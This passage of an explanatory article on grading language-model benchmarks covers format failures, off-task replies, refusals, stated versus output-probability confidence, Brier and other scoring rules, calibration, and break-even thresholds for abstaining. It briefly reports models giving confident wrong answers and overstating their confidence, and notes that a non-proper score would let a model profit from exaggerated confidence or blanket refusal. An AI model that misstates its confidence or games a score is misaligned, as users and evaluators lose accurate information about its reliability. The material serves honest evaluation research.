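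The smallest of the three models, gemma3, formatted its replies perfectly, but that proves little about what it knew. Martella and colleagues put 186 of its replies under "plausible confusion" and report that it kept giving the same answer, the template WasteContainer under the subject WasteManagement. That pair is also the sample answer printed in the prompt, so the model may have copied it. When gemma3 had no list and could name any template, it got eight of ten names right. This doesn't establish deep knowledge either, since a record often contains the name of its own template. A simple word-matching program picked the right template from the list for 81.6% of the records.

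An evaluator can test for the effect of format by grading the same replies more leniently. Epstein did this for the Australian clinical questions. The grader for those questions requires every field to match the answer key exactly and sorts replies into correct, declined and confident error (here, any wrong answer given without declining). Kimi K2.6 was correct on 61.8% of questions, declined 14.7% and made confident errors on 23.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had nearly the same accuracy, 60.6%, but declined only 2.2% and made confident errors on 37.2%.

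Some of these errors might have been right answers in the wrong form. On the 24 questions that still allowed free text, the models had given 458 wrong answers. Epstein found that a program that ignored capital letters, underscores, types of dash and opening articles would mark 20 of them (about 4%) correct. Exact matching therefore seems to account for few of the remaining errors, although such a program cannot recognize a paraphrase.

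The problem had been worse in an earlier version of the test. Models lost points for writing "the entire limb" when the key said "entire_limb", or for using a different dash in "2-6". Epstein replaced the free-text fields with lists of options on eleven questions, nine of them in a single revision. The models answered each question twice, once on its own and once with the text of the relevant rule. On those nine questions, the number of cases in which a model was wrong both times fell from 107 to 16. Every model's accuracy without the rule text also rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. But picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one, so the gains reflect both fairer grading and an easier test. The lenient program would have removed only 25 of the 107 cases, and most of the others involved paraphrases that a human would have had to judge.

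How much a format failure should count against a model also depends on how the output will be used. A person reading phi3.5's reply would hardly notice the extra letters in "datamodellename", but a program that passes the result to a database would get an empty field, even if the model knew the answer.

### Off-task replies

A reply can be readable and accurate but still useless. Teachers have long seen this in students' work, and research on automated grading had a label for it before chatbots became common. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a competition in which programs sorted students' short answers into five categories. The aim was to support tutoring software, which needs to know how an answer is flawed before it can give useful help.

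A correct answer is a complete paraphrase of the reference answer, and a "partially correct incomplete" one contains only some of the required information. A contradictory answer conflicts with the reference answer. An irrelevant answer discusses the subject without answering the question, while a non-domain answer has no subject content at all. The table gives an example of each label for a question about how students separated salt from water. The reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt. The examples of correct and non-domain answers come from Dzikovska and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

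The scores in the table come from *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026). Zhao and Li had three language models grade 996 answers from SciEntsBank, one of the two collections used in the competition. The models rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities instead of assigning the five labels, and Zhao and Li averaged the ratings for each original label.

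| Label | Example | GPT | DeepSeek | Qianwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The water dried up and left the salt." | 3.18 | 3.13 | 2.92 |
| Partially correct incomplete | "The salt was left behind." | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| Irrelevant | "Salt dissolves in water." | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Contradictory | "The salt evaporated and left the water." | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Non-domain | "I don't know." | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

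All three models scored irrelevant answers above contradictory ones, although the gap was small for GPT. The rating scheme partly explains this. It covers five qualities: including the right concepts, relating them correctly, giving complete reasoning, avoiding contradictions and staying within the subject. An irrelevant remark about salt can earn points for the last two.

Non-domain answers had the lowest scores, which puts "I don't know" below a contradiction. OpenAI's guidelines for its models do the opposite and rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Scoring a blank lowest suits a teacher, who wants evidence of what a student understands and gets more of it from a confused answer. A user who wants a fact is better off with a blank than a wrong answer. The non-domain averages are also unreliable because only about one SciEntsBank answer in 200 to 250 has this label, so a random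 sample of 996 would contain four or five.

The non-domain label also mixes replies that should be separate in a language-model benchmark. Dzikovska and colleagues give "I don't know", "what the book says" and "you are stupid" as examples. The first is an abstention, and the other two are off-task. In a simplified version of the competition, they merged partially correct, irrelevant and non-domain answers into an "incorrect" category, leaving "correct" and "contradictory" as the other two labels.

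How often students go off-task depends heavily on the setting. In the SciEntsBank test data, which came from science assessments, 27% of answers were irrelevant and 0.4% were non-domain. When students typed answers to a tutoring program about electricity, 3% were irrelevant and 5% were non-domain. A benchmark designer therefore can't assume that a category that was rare in one test will be rare in another.

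Finer categories also make grading harder. The program with the best average for the five labels scored 0.43, where 1 means perfect labelling, but it averaged 0.69 when it only had to choose between correct and incorrect. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because more labels leave more room for mistakes. Language models can now assign the labels from a written description alone. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) includes a prompt that lists the five labels and asks for one per answer, with a brief justification. One of its sample questions asks for the function of mitochondria. The reference answer is that they generate most of a cell's ATP, the molecule that carries energy, and the student writes that the mitochondria is "the powerhouse of the cell". A lenient grader could call this correct, while a strict one could call it incomplete or even irrelevant, since a student can repeat the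 slogan without knowing what it means.

### Abstentions, refusals and clarifying questions

Replies can leave the user without an answer for different reasons. Suppose a benchmark asks for the largest daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The last two columns show the verdicts under the grading instructions of SimpleQA and CRAG, and "probably" again marks an inferred verdict.

| Reply | Category | SimpleQA | CRAG |
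|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Not attempted | Missing |
| "I can't give medical advice." | Policy refusal | Not attempted | Probably missing |
| "Do you mean tablets or an injection?" | Clarifying question | Not attempted | Missing |
| "Paracetamol is also called acetaminophen." | Off-task reply | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "The largest daily dose is" | Format failure | Not attempted | Unclear |

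All five replies count as "not attempted" in SimpleQA, because each omits the reference answer without contradicting it. CRAG counts irrelevant information as incorrect, so the true remark about acetaminophen loses a point under CRAG but not under SimpleQA.

An abstention suggests that the model doesn't know the answer or isn't sure of it. A policy refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, since a model may know a drug's dose and still decline to give it because of its developer's rules. Counting refusals as abstentions would give such a model credit for recognizing the limits of its knowledge when it was only avoiding a topic. Inspect has a separate reason code for refusals, so evaluators can count them even though they score zero, like empty replies.

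Some refusals come from a provider's filter rather than the model. When the filter blocks a question, the test software receives an error instead of a reply. Artificial Analysis notes that scores may fall if every available provider of a model blocks a question, though it considers the effect too small to matter. Retrying can't fix this kind of error, because the filter will block the question again.

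A clarifying question may be the best reply to an ambiguous prompt. In a single-turn test, though, nobody answers it, so the model cannot earn the point. In its benchmark of long office projects, Artificial Analysis tells models that they cannot interact with the user and should record any clarifying assumptions in their final summary. A model can then point out an ambiguity and still deliver an answer.

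Older research often grouped most of these replies together. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted replies from 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, dating from 2020 to 2023, into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, each with 15 prompt wordings. Early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more training in following instructions were correct more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often instead of avoiding the question.

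Zhou and colleagues define avoidance to include hedges, refusals, explanations of why the model will not answer, and text that merely happens not to be an answer. They add correct and avoidant replies to get a measure called prudence. A model that responds to a sum with an unrelated sentence therefore scores the same on prudence as one that admits it cannot do the sum.

Counting off-task replies and admissions of ignorance together as avoidance complicates the comparison over time, because many of the early models had no training in following instructions and just continued whatever text they received. Avoidance may therefore have fallen partly because later models stay on the subject, and only partly because they admit ignorance less often. Wrong answers rose in either case, which matters to users because a plausible error is harder to spot than an off-topic reply. But the combined category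 cannot show how cautious the early models were or how much of that caution was lost.

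## Confidence as part of the grade

A wrong answer does less harm if the model warns that it may be wrong. Some graders therefore record how confident a model was as well as whether it was right, so that they can penalize a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. But evaluators use "confidence" to mean at least three different things, and the meaning they choose affects which mistakes count as confident.

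### Tone, stated confidence and output probability

Confidence can mean the tone of a reply: "It was 1921" sounds surer than "perhaps 1921". It can also mean stated confidence, a number or level that the model gives when prompted for one, such as "90 out of 100" or "high".

A third meaning of confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer as it generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an evaluator who can see these probabilities can check how likely the model was to choose option B, for example. Companies often don't show these probabilities to outside users, which is one reason *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests stated confidence instead.

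The definition of a confident error varies accordingly. AusClinBench counts any wrong answer as a confident error if the model did not decline to answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six AI labs, calls a model "confidently wrong" if it gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. The table applies four definitions to two invented replies, both of which are wrong because the reference answer is 1923.

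| What makes an error "confident" | "It was 1921" (stated 60, output probability 95%) | "Perhaps 1921" (stated 90, output probability 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not decline | Yes | Yes |
| The wording has no hedge | Yes | No |
| Stated confidence is above 80 | No | Yes |
| Output probability is above 80% | Yes | No |

Real models show gaps of this kind too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their output probability for the same answers on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test. The main models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their output probability and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Some replies gave confidence in a format the grading program could not read, so asking for a number creates a new kind of format failure.

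Asking a model to state its confidence can change its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages, with one prompt for stated confidence and another for output probability. The models chose the same option under both prompts on only 73% of the questions. In these languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points for stated confidence and 43 for output probability. In English, the two measures were about equally good.

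### Confidence-based marking

Teachers worked out how to put stated confidence into a grade long before language models existed. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995), describes a scheme for medical students in London. After each answer, the student declares one of three confidence levels, which sets the marks at stake:

| Declared level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
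|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | −2 |
| High | 3 | −6 |

Let *p* be the student's probability of being right. The average mark at each level is then:

- low: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- medium: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2
- high: 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6

Medium beats low when 4*p* − 2 is greater than *p*, which happens when *p* is above 2/3. High beats medium when 9*p* − 6 is greater than 4*p* − 2, which happens when *p* is above 4/5. A student therefore does best by declaring low up to 67%, medium from there to 80%, and high above that. The averages for three students show what a false declaration costs:

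| Probability of being right | Declares low | Declares medium | Declares high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The student who is 70% sure loses an average of half a mark per question by overstating their confidence and a tenth of a mark by understating it. A blank earns 0, so even a wild guess at the low level is worth making. The scheme doesn't discourage guessing, but it gives students a reason to report low confidence when they guess.

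Students seem to judge their confidence well. In 107 practice sessions on true-or-false physiology questions, Gardner-Medwin found that answers were right 56% of the time at low confidence, 71% at medium and 83% at high. Each figure falls within the range where that confidence level gives the highest expected score. In four sessions, though, students were clearly overconfident when they declared high confidence.

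Confidence-based marks measured knowledge more reliably than a plain count of right answers. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking* (2006), analyzed six exams with about 350 students each. Random variation, relative to the real differences between students, fell from 14.6% with plain counts to 8.1% with confidence-based marks. Confidence-based marks on one half of an exam also predicted the number of right answers on the other half better than the number of right answers on the first half did. This suggests that the gain did not come only from measuring a separate skill, the ability to judge one's own confidence.

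The marks need to be chosen carefully. Gardner-Medwin criticizes a similar-looking table in which wrong answers lose 1, 2 and 3 marks instead of 0, 2 and 6. The average mark is then 2*p* − 1 at the low level, twice that at medium and three times that at high. If *p* is above one half, high is always best, and if it is below one half, a blank is best. A student who honestly declares low or medium can only lose marks by it, so the table rewards bluffing.

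The opposite mistake is to punish confident errors without rewarding confident right answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark at every level, while errors still lose 0, 2 and 6 marks. The average marks become *p*, 3*p* − 2 and 7*p* − 6, and low is best for anyone who is not completely certain. A student who is 95% sure would average 0.95 by declaring low and 0.65 by declaring high. A benchmark that only adds an extra deduction for confident errors has the same flaw, because a model can avoid the deduction by never sounding sure.

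Even a sound table may suit some questions better than others. On a true-or-false question, a person's favored answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the three levels divide the range from 50% to 100% fairly evenly. With more options or free text, "low" covers everything from 0% to 67%. For such questions Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which move the switching points to 1/2 and 3/4. But data from inexperienced users suggested that they instinctively chose levels that fitted the original table better.

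*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave the original table to 31 language models on multiple-choice questions. The models declared high confidence on two easier tests, ARC and MMLU, but less on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, so their confidence partly reflected how hard the questions were. The models' ranking by score was close to their ranking by accuracy.

### From levels to a continuous score

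If a model states its confidence as a percentage, a grader can use the number directly. The most common formula is the Brier score. If *x* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one answer is (*x* − *y*)². The score for a test is the average over all answers, and lower is better. A right answer stated at 90% scores 0.01, a wrong answer at 60% scores 0.36, and a wrong answer at 90% scores 0.81.

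The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by stating something other than their true belief. Suppose a model believes that it has probability *q* of being right but states *x*. It expects to pay

*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = (*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the stated confidence, and the term before it is smallest when *x* equals *q*. Without the squares, the rule would not be proper. If the penalty were the distance between *x* and *y*, a model that was 70% confident would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

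The Brier score is closely related to Gardner-Medwin's table, which can be read as a set of bets. Every answer includes a bet that wins 1 or loses nothing. Declaring medium confidence adds a second bet that wins 1 or loses 2, which is worth taking when confidence is above 2/3. Declaring high confidence adds a third that wins 1 or loses 4, which is worth taking above 4/5. Someone who wants the best average score takes every bet whose threshold is below their true confidence and no others. Adding bets at other thresholds makes the scheme finer, and a bet at every threshold between 0 and 1 makes it continuous.

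*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) builds the Brier score this way, with penalties instead of bets. At each threshold *θ*, a wrong answer with confidence above *θ* gets a penalty of 2*θ*, and a right answer with confidence below *θ* gets a penalty of 2(1 − *θ*). A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 gets a penalty of 2*θ* at every threshold from 0 to 0.9, and integrating these penalties gives 0.9², or 0.81. A right answer with the same confidence is penalized only at thresholds above 0.9, for a total of 0.1², or 0.01. Both totals match the Brier score.

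The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that this construction is general. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that every reasonably well-behaved proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of single-threshold penalties, and that every such mixture is proper. Proper rules therefore differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It weights threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%, and a model that states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

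*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper rules often rank the same forecasters differently. Choosing a proper rule therefore still involves judging which levels of confidence matter most.

Grading confidence in levels ignores differences within a level. In the audit of question-answering systems, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Both numbers are above 4/5, the threshold for "high" confidence in Gardner-Medwin's table, so the model would get the same score whether it put its confidence at 82% or 98%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, stating 98% every time would give an average of 0.173, against 0.148 for stating 82%. The difference matters to a user, who would expect one error in fifty answers and get nearly one in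 five.

On the other hand, levels are easier to understand. Few people could say what a Brier score of 0.173 means, but "right 82% of the time when it declared high confidence" is clear without explanation. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers on the online course platform, uses the same three-level table, and it numbers the levels instead of using phrases such as "fairly sure" because people interpret such phrases differently.

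Stated percentages may also be less precise than they look. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict when people would die and to estimate how likely each prediction was to be close. Models without extended reasoning gave rounded figures 91% of the time, and reasoning models did so 61% of the time. Grouping such figures into a few levels loses less information than it would if every percentage point were meaningful.

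### Doubt about the answer and doubt placed on "I don't know"

The Brier score in its simplest form looks only at the answer that the model chose. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that it also matters where the rest of the model's probability goes. The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the output probability of each one. With *c* for the probability on the correct option, *w* for the total on the wrong options and *k* for "I don't know", the standard version is

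DCS = (*c* − *w*) × (1 − *k*)

The score runs from −1, when all the probability is on wrong options, to 1, when it is all on the correct one. If it is all on "I don't know", the score is 0. Evaluators can also multiply *c* and *w* by weights of their own to make errors more or less costly. Burns gives the example of two models that both put 40% on the correct option, C:

| | A | B | C (correct) | D | "I don't know" | DCS |
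|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.188 |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.116 |

The DCS is (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 for Model 1 and (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 for Model 2. Both models would choose C and get full marks for accuracy. Their DCS differs because Model 1 puts most of its remaining probability on wrong answers, while Model 2 puts most of it on "I don't know".

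Burns tested six small open models on twelve benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Burns takes the negative scores as a sign that the models have a significant tendency to hallucinate.

The number of options is a simpler explanation for at least some of these scores. A model with no relevant knowledge that spreads its probability evenly over two options and "I don't know" gets a DCS of 0. With four options, it gets (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32, although it is no more overconfident. On MMLU, which has four options, the oldest of the six models, DialoGPT-Medium, scored −0.34, close to the even-spread score. On COPA and PIQA, which have two options, all six models scored slightly above zero. A negative DCS can therefore result from a lack of knowledge as well as from overconfidence.

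The DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that a factual question has a definite answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model to report how often each option is correct. Gardner-Medwin had answered a similar objection in 1995. Canberra either is or is not the capital of Australia, but a person can still be 70% confident that it is, and that confidence is well judged if the person is right about 70% of the time when they are that confident.

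Because the score isn't proper, it can reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. If a model is 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of another, and its output probabilities match, its expected DCS is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. Putting all the probability on the likelier option raises the expected score to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. When the model is less than 50% sure of its best option, it scores best on average by putting all the probability on "I don't know". Training a model to maximize the DCS would therefore push it toward all-or-nothing probabilities and eliminate the spread of doubt that the score is meant to measure. The DCS is better suited to evaluating models that haven't been trained on it.

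### How well stated confidence tracks correctness

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers for which it states 70% confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A variant squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the result, which makes large gaps count more.

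Humanity's Last Exam, the set of difficult academic questions, reports this squared variant beside accuracy. The models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, includes these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
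| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

By December 2026 the top model on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. Some of the improvement in calibration follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 87 at 3% accuracy and only 35 at 55% accuracy, even if it were no better at judging its own answers. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the differences between models, since the next two on the leaderboard are both right on about 46.5% of the questions and have calibration errors of 20 and 51.

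Models also look more overconfident on difficult questions than on easier ones. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages.

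The questions about lifespans let Michael and colleagues vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supplied the real probability. For the one-year range, models gave 34.2% on average when the real figure was 9.6%. The reasoning models did far better overall, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others (on a scale from 0 to 1).

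People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation for it. If stated confidence is only loosely related to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if the model is not overconfident in general. A model can then get a low calibration error on a hard test by stating low confidence on every question. In 2025 Scale AI checked OpenAI's o3 for this on easy arithmetic problems. The model answered 96.7% of them correctly, but its stated confidence averaged only 84%, while three other OpenAI models stated 99% or 100%.

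Some newer models do about as well as a person when confidence is part of the grade. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing blindly and reporting 25% confidence gives 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

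ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated and Gemini as the most accurate, but the two tie on the published Brier score. That score also mixes calibration with accuracy, so it can't settle which of them judges its own answers better. Replies with no readable answer, including refusals to quote copyrighted books, count as a random guess at 25% confidence. The five models below the guessing baseline would therefore have improved their scores by refusing every question.

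A model can be well calibrated on average even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% every time has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this separately in a case study of how well six leading models judge the age of a text's author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. The task is narrow, though, and Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence did separate right from wrong answers in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

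The six models in the case study also differed widely and consistently in their average confidence. With models like these, a fixed cutoff for counting an answer as confident, such as "above 80", would mostly reflect which model was answering. A habitually cautious model would have few confident errors even if it was just as confident when wrong as when right.

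## What the weights say about when to answer

In Gardner-Medwin's marking table, a student should switch confidence levels at 2/3 and 4/5 because neighboring levels have the same average mark there. Any set of weights for correct, wrong and abstained likewise has a break-even confidence, at which answering and abstaining have the same average score. A model gets its best average score by answering when its chance of being right is above the break-even confidence and abstaining when it is below.

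### Finding the break-even confidence

Let *c*, *a* and *w* be the points for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let *p* be the probability of being right. Answering earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and abstaining earns *a* for certain. Answering is therefore better when

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *a*

Subtracting *w* from both sides gives *p*(*c* − *w*) > *a* − *w*. As long as right answers earn more than wrong ones, dividing by *c* − *w* gives the break-even confidence *t*:

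*p* > *t*, where *t* = (*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, this becomes *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Error penalty *L* | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 (net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The penalty needed for a chosen break-even confidence *t* is *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). It grows steeply near certainty, from 9 at *t* = 90% to 99 at *t* = 99%.

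A model that always abstains scores zero, so a model with a negative score would have done better to abstain on every question. A model scores above zero only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct is higher than the break-even confidence *t*. Wei and colleagues point out that with a penalty of 9, a model has to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested in 2024 managed this.

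A model can get a positive score without abstaining at the right times. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and a model answers 100 questions. On the 50 easier ones it gets 48 right and 2 wrong, for 42 points. On the 50 harder ones it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, for −30 points. Its total is 12, but it would have scored 42 by abstaining on the harder half.

### Penalizing errors or rewarding abstention

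Adding the same number to every weight, or multiplying every weight by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of models. The break-even confidence also stays the same, because the formula for *t* is a ratio of differences between weights.

This makes a penalty for errors interchangeable with a reward for abstaining. For example, adding 3 to weights of 1 for correct, 0 for abstained and −3 for wrong gives 4, 3 and 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. The new scheme has no penalty for errors and gives three-quarters of a point for "I don't know", but the break-even confidence is still 75%. Kalai and colleagues give the general conversion, in which a penalty of *L* is equivalent to an abstention reward of *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*). Subtracting *t* from a score under the reward scheme and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the score under the penalty scheme.

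Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their prompts because the incentive is easier to see. The wording "abstaining earns 75% credit" gives the break-even point directly, while with "errors cost 3 points" the model has to calculate it. In a small comparison, the two wordings seemed to give similar results.

People do not always respond the same way to equivalent scoring rules. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002) reports three experiments in which participants said how certain they would need to be to answer a test question. They tended to guess more when the scoring rule made them think about potential losses, or when they expected a low grade. This fits prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Deducting points to discourage guessing could therefore lead to more guessing than an equivalent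 reward for leaving a question blank.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers had worked out when a machine should abstain long before language models existed. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for when a system that sorts patterns into classes should "reject" a pattern instead of classifying it, for instance so that a person can look at it.

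Chow's rule is to reject a pattern when the probability of the likeliest class is below a threshold. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, relate the threshold to three costs: *w*(c) for a correct classification, *w*(r) for a rejection and *w*(e) for an error. In those terms, the system should classify the pattern when

*p* > 1 − (*w*(r) − *w*(c)) / (*w*(e) − *w*(c))

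This is the break-even formula again, with penalties in place of points. If the penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same numbers to show that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. The decision is the same at 88% and 96%, because both are above 80%. A system with only a rough sense of its own confidence can therefore follow the rule perfectly if it can tell which side of the threshold the probability is on.

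The rule requires accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using Chow's threshold when probabilities are only estimated from data, and favors setting the threshold from the system's measured error rates. Suppose a language model assigns its answers an 85% chance of being right, but only 70% of them are. With a penalty of 3, it will answer because 85% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose an average of 0.2 points per question (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2).

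Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model's probabilities can differ from its real chance of being right. They gave models 30 competition mathematics problems and made the system abstain whenever the output probability of any token in the answer was below 99%. They scored the results with four penalties, averaging over 64 runs. The table compares the abstaining system with one that answered every problem.

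| Error penalty | Break-even confidence | Change for DeepSeek 14B | Change for Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.34 | −0.78 |
| 0.25 | 20% | −0.11 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | 33% | +0.12 | +1.10 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.59 | +2.98 |

A 99% cutoff helped both models at the two highest penalties, even though it is far above the break-even points of 50% or lower, because the answers it removed were mostly wrong. Judging by the changes in the scores, about 26% of the removed answers were right for DeepSeek 14B and about 17% for Phi 4. Abstaining raises the score when that share is below the break-even confidence, so Phi 4 already gains at a penalty of 0.25, while DeepSeek 14B starts to gain only at 0.5.

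### Deductions for guessing on exams

The traditional penalty on multiple-choice exams deducts 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where *n* is the number of options per question. According to Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, the inventors of this penalty assumed that a student either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all the options. With five options, a blind guesser gets on average one question right for every four wrong, so deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer cancels the gains from guessing. A student with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank would score 25 − 12/4 = 22.

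Putting *L* = 1/(*n* − 1) into the break-even formula gives *t* = 1/*n*, which is the chance of a blind guess being right:

| Options | Deduction for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 5 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 10% |

The deduction therefore makes a blind guess worth zero on average, the same as a blank, while any better guess still gains points on average. Frary gives the example of a student who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 questions. Guessing among the other three should produce 5 right and 10 wrong answers, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. Exam instructions used to tell students not to guess if they were unsure, which put those who obeyed at a disadvantage. By the time Frary was writing, nearly all instructions encouraged students to guess whenever they could eliminate an option.

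*To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) concludes that, for someone who wants the highest expected score, answering is never worse than leaving a blank. It recommends counting only right answers, partly because students differ in their motives and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005) calls penalties for errors "irrational". Frary is milder, reporting that studies have generally found only minimal benefits or harms from such penalties.

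These objections apply only partly to language models. A timid student who leaves blanks despite the instructions loses marks for a trait the exam was not meant to test. A benchmark, however, may well be meant to test whether a model abstains at the right time, so differences in that behavior are part of the result. Models also judge their uncertainty poorly, but the evaluator may want to measure that too.

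The exam deduction is still a weak tool for this purpose. *Check The Scoreboard* applied it to language models and found that GPT models rarely abstained. On a four-option question, a model should answer whenever it is more than 25% sure, so rarely abstaining is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. The deduction also shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, it would be 1/364 of a point. Free-text questions have so many possible answers that scoring with the deduction gives almost the same result as plain accuracy.

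If nobody abstains, the deduction cannot change the ranking either, because a test-taker with *R* right answers out of *N* scores *R* − (*N* − *R*)/(*n* − 1), which depends only on *R*. Frary notes that this makes the two kinds of score equivalent for comparing students.

### Adding partial credit

With a category for partly correct answers, the decision depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a fully correct answer, *q* the chance of a partly correct one and *h* the points for partial correctness. A wrong answer loses *L* and an abstention earns 0, so answering is better when

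*p* + *hq* − *L*(1 − *p* − *q*) > 0

Solving for *p* gives the new break-even point:

*p* > [*L* − *q*(*h* + *L*)] / (1 + *L*)

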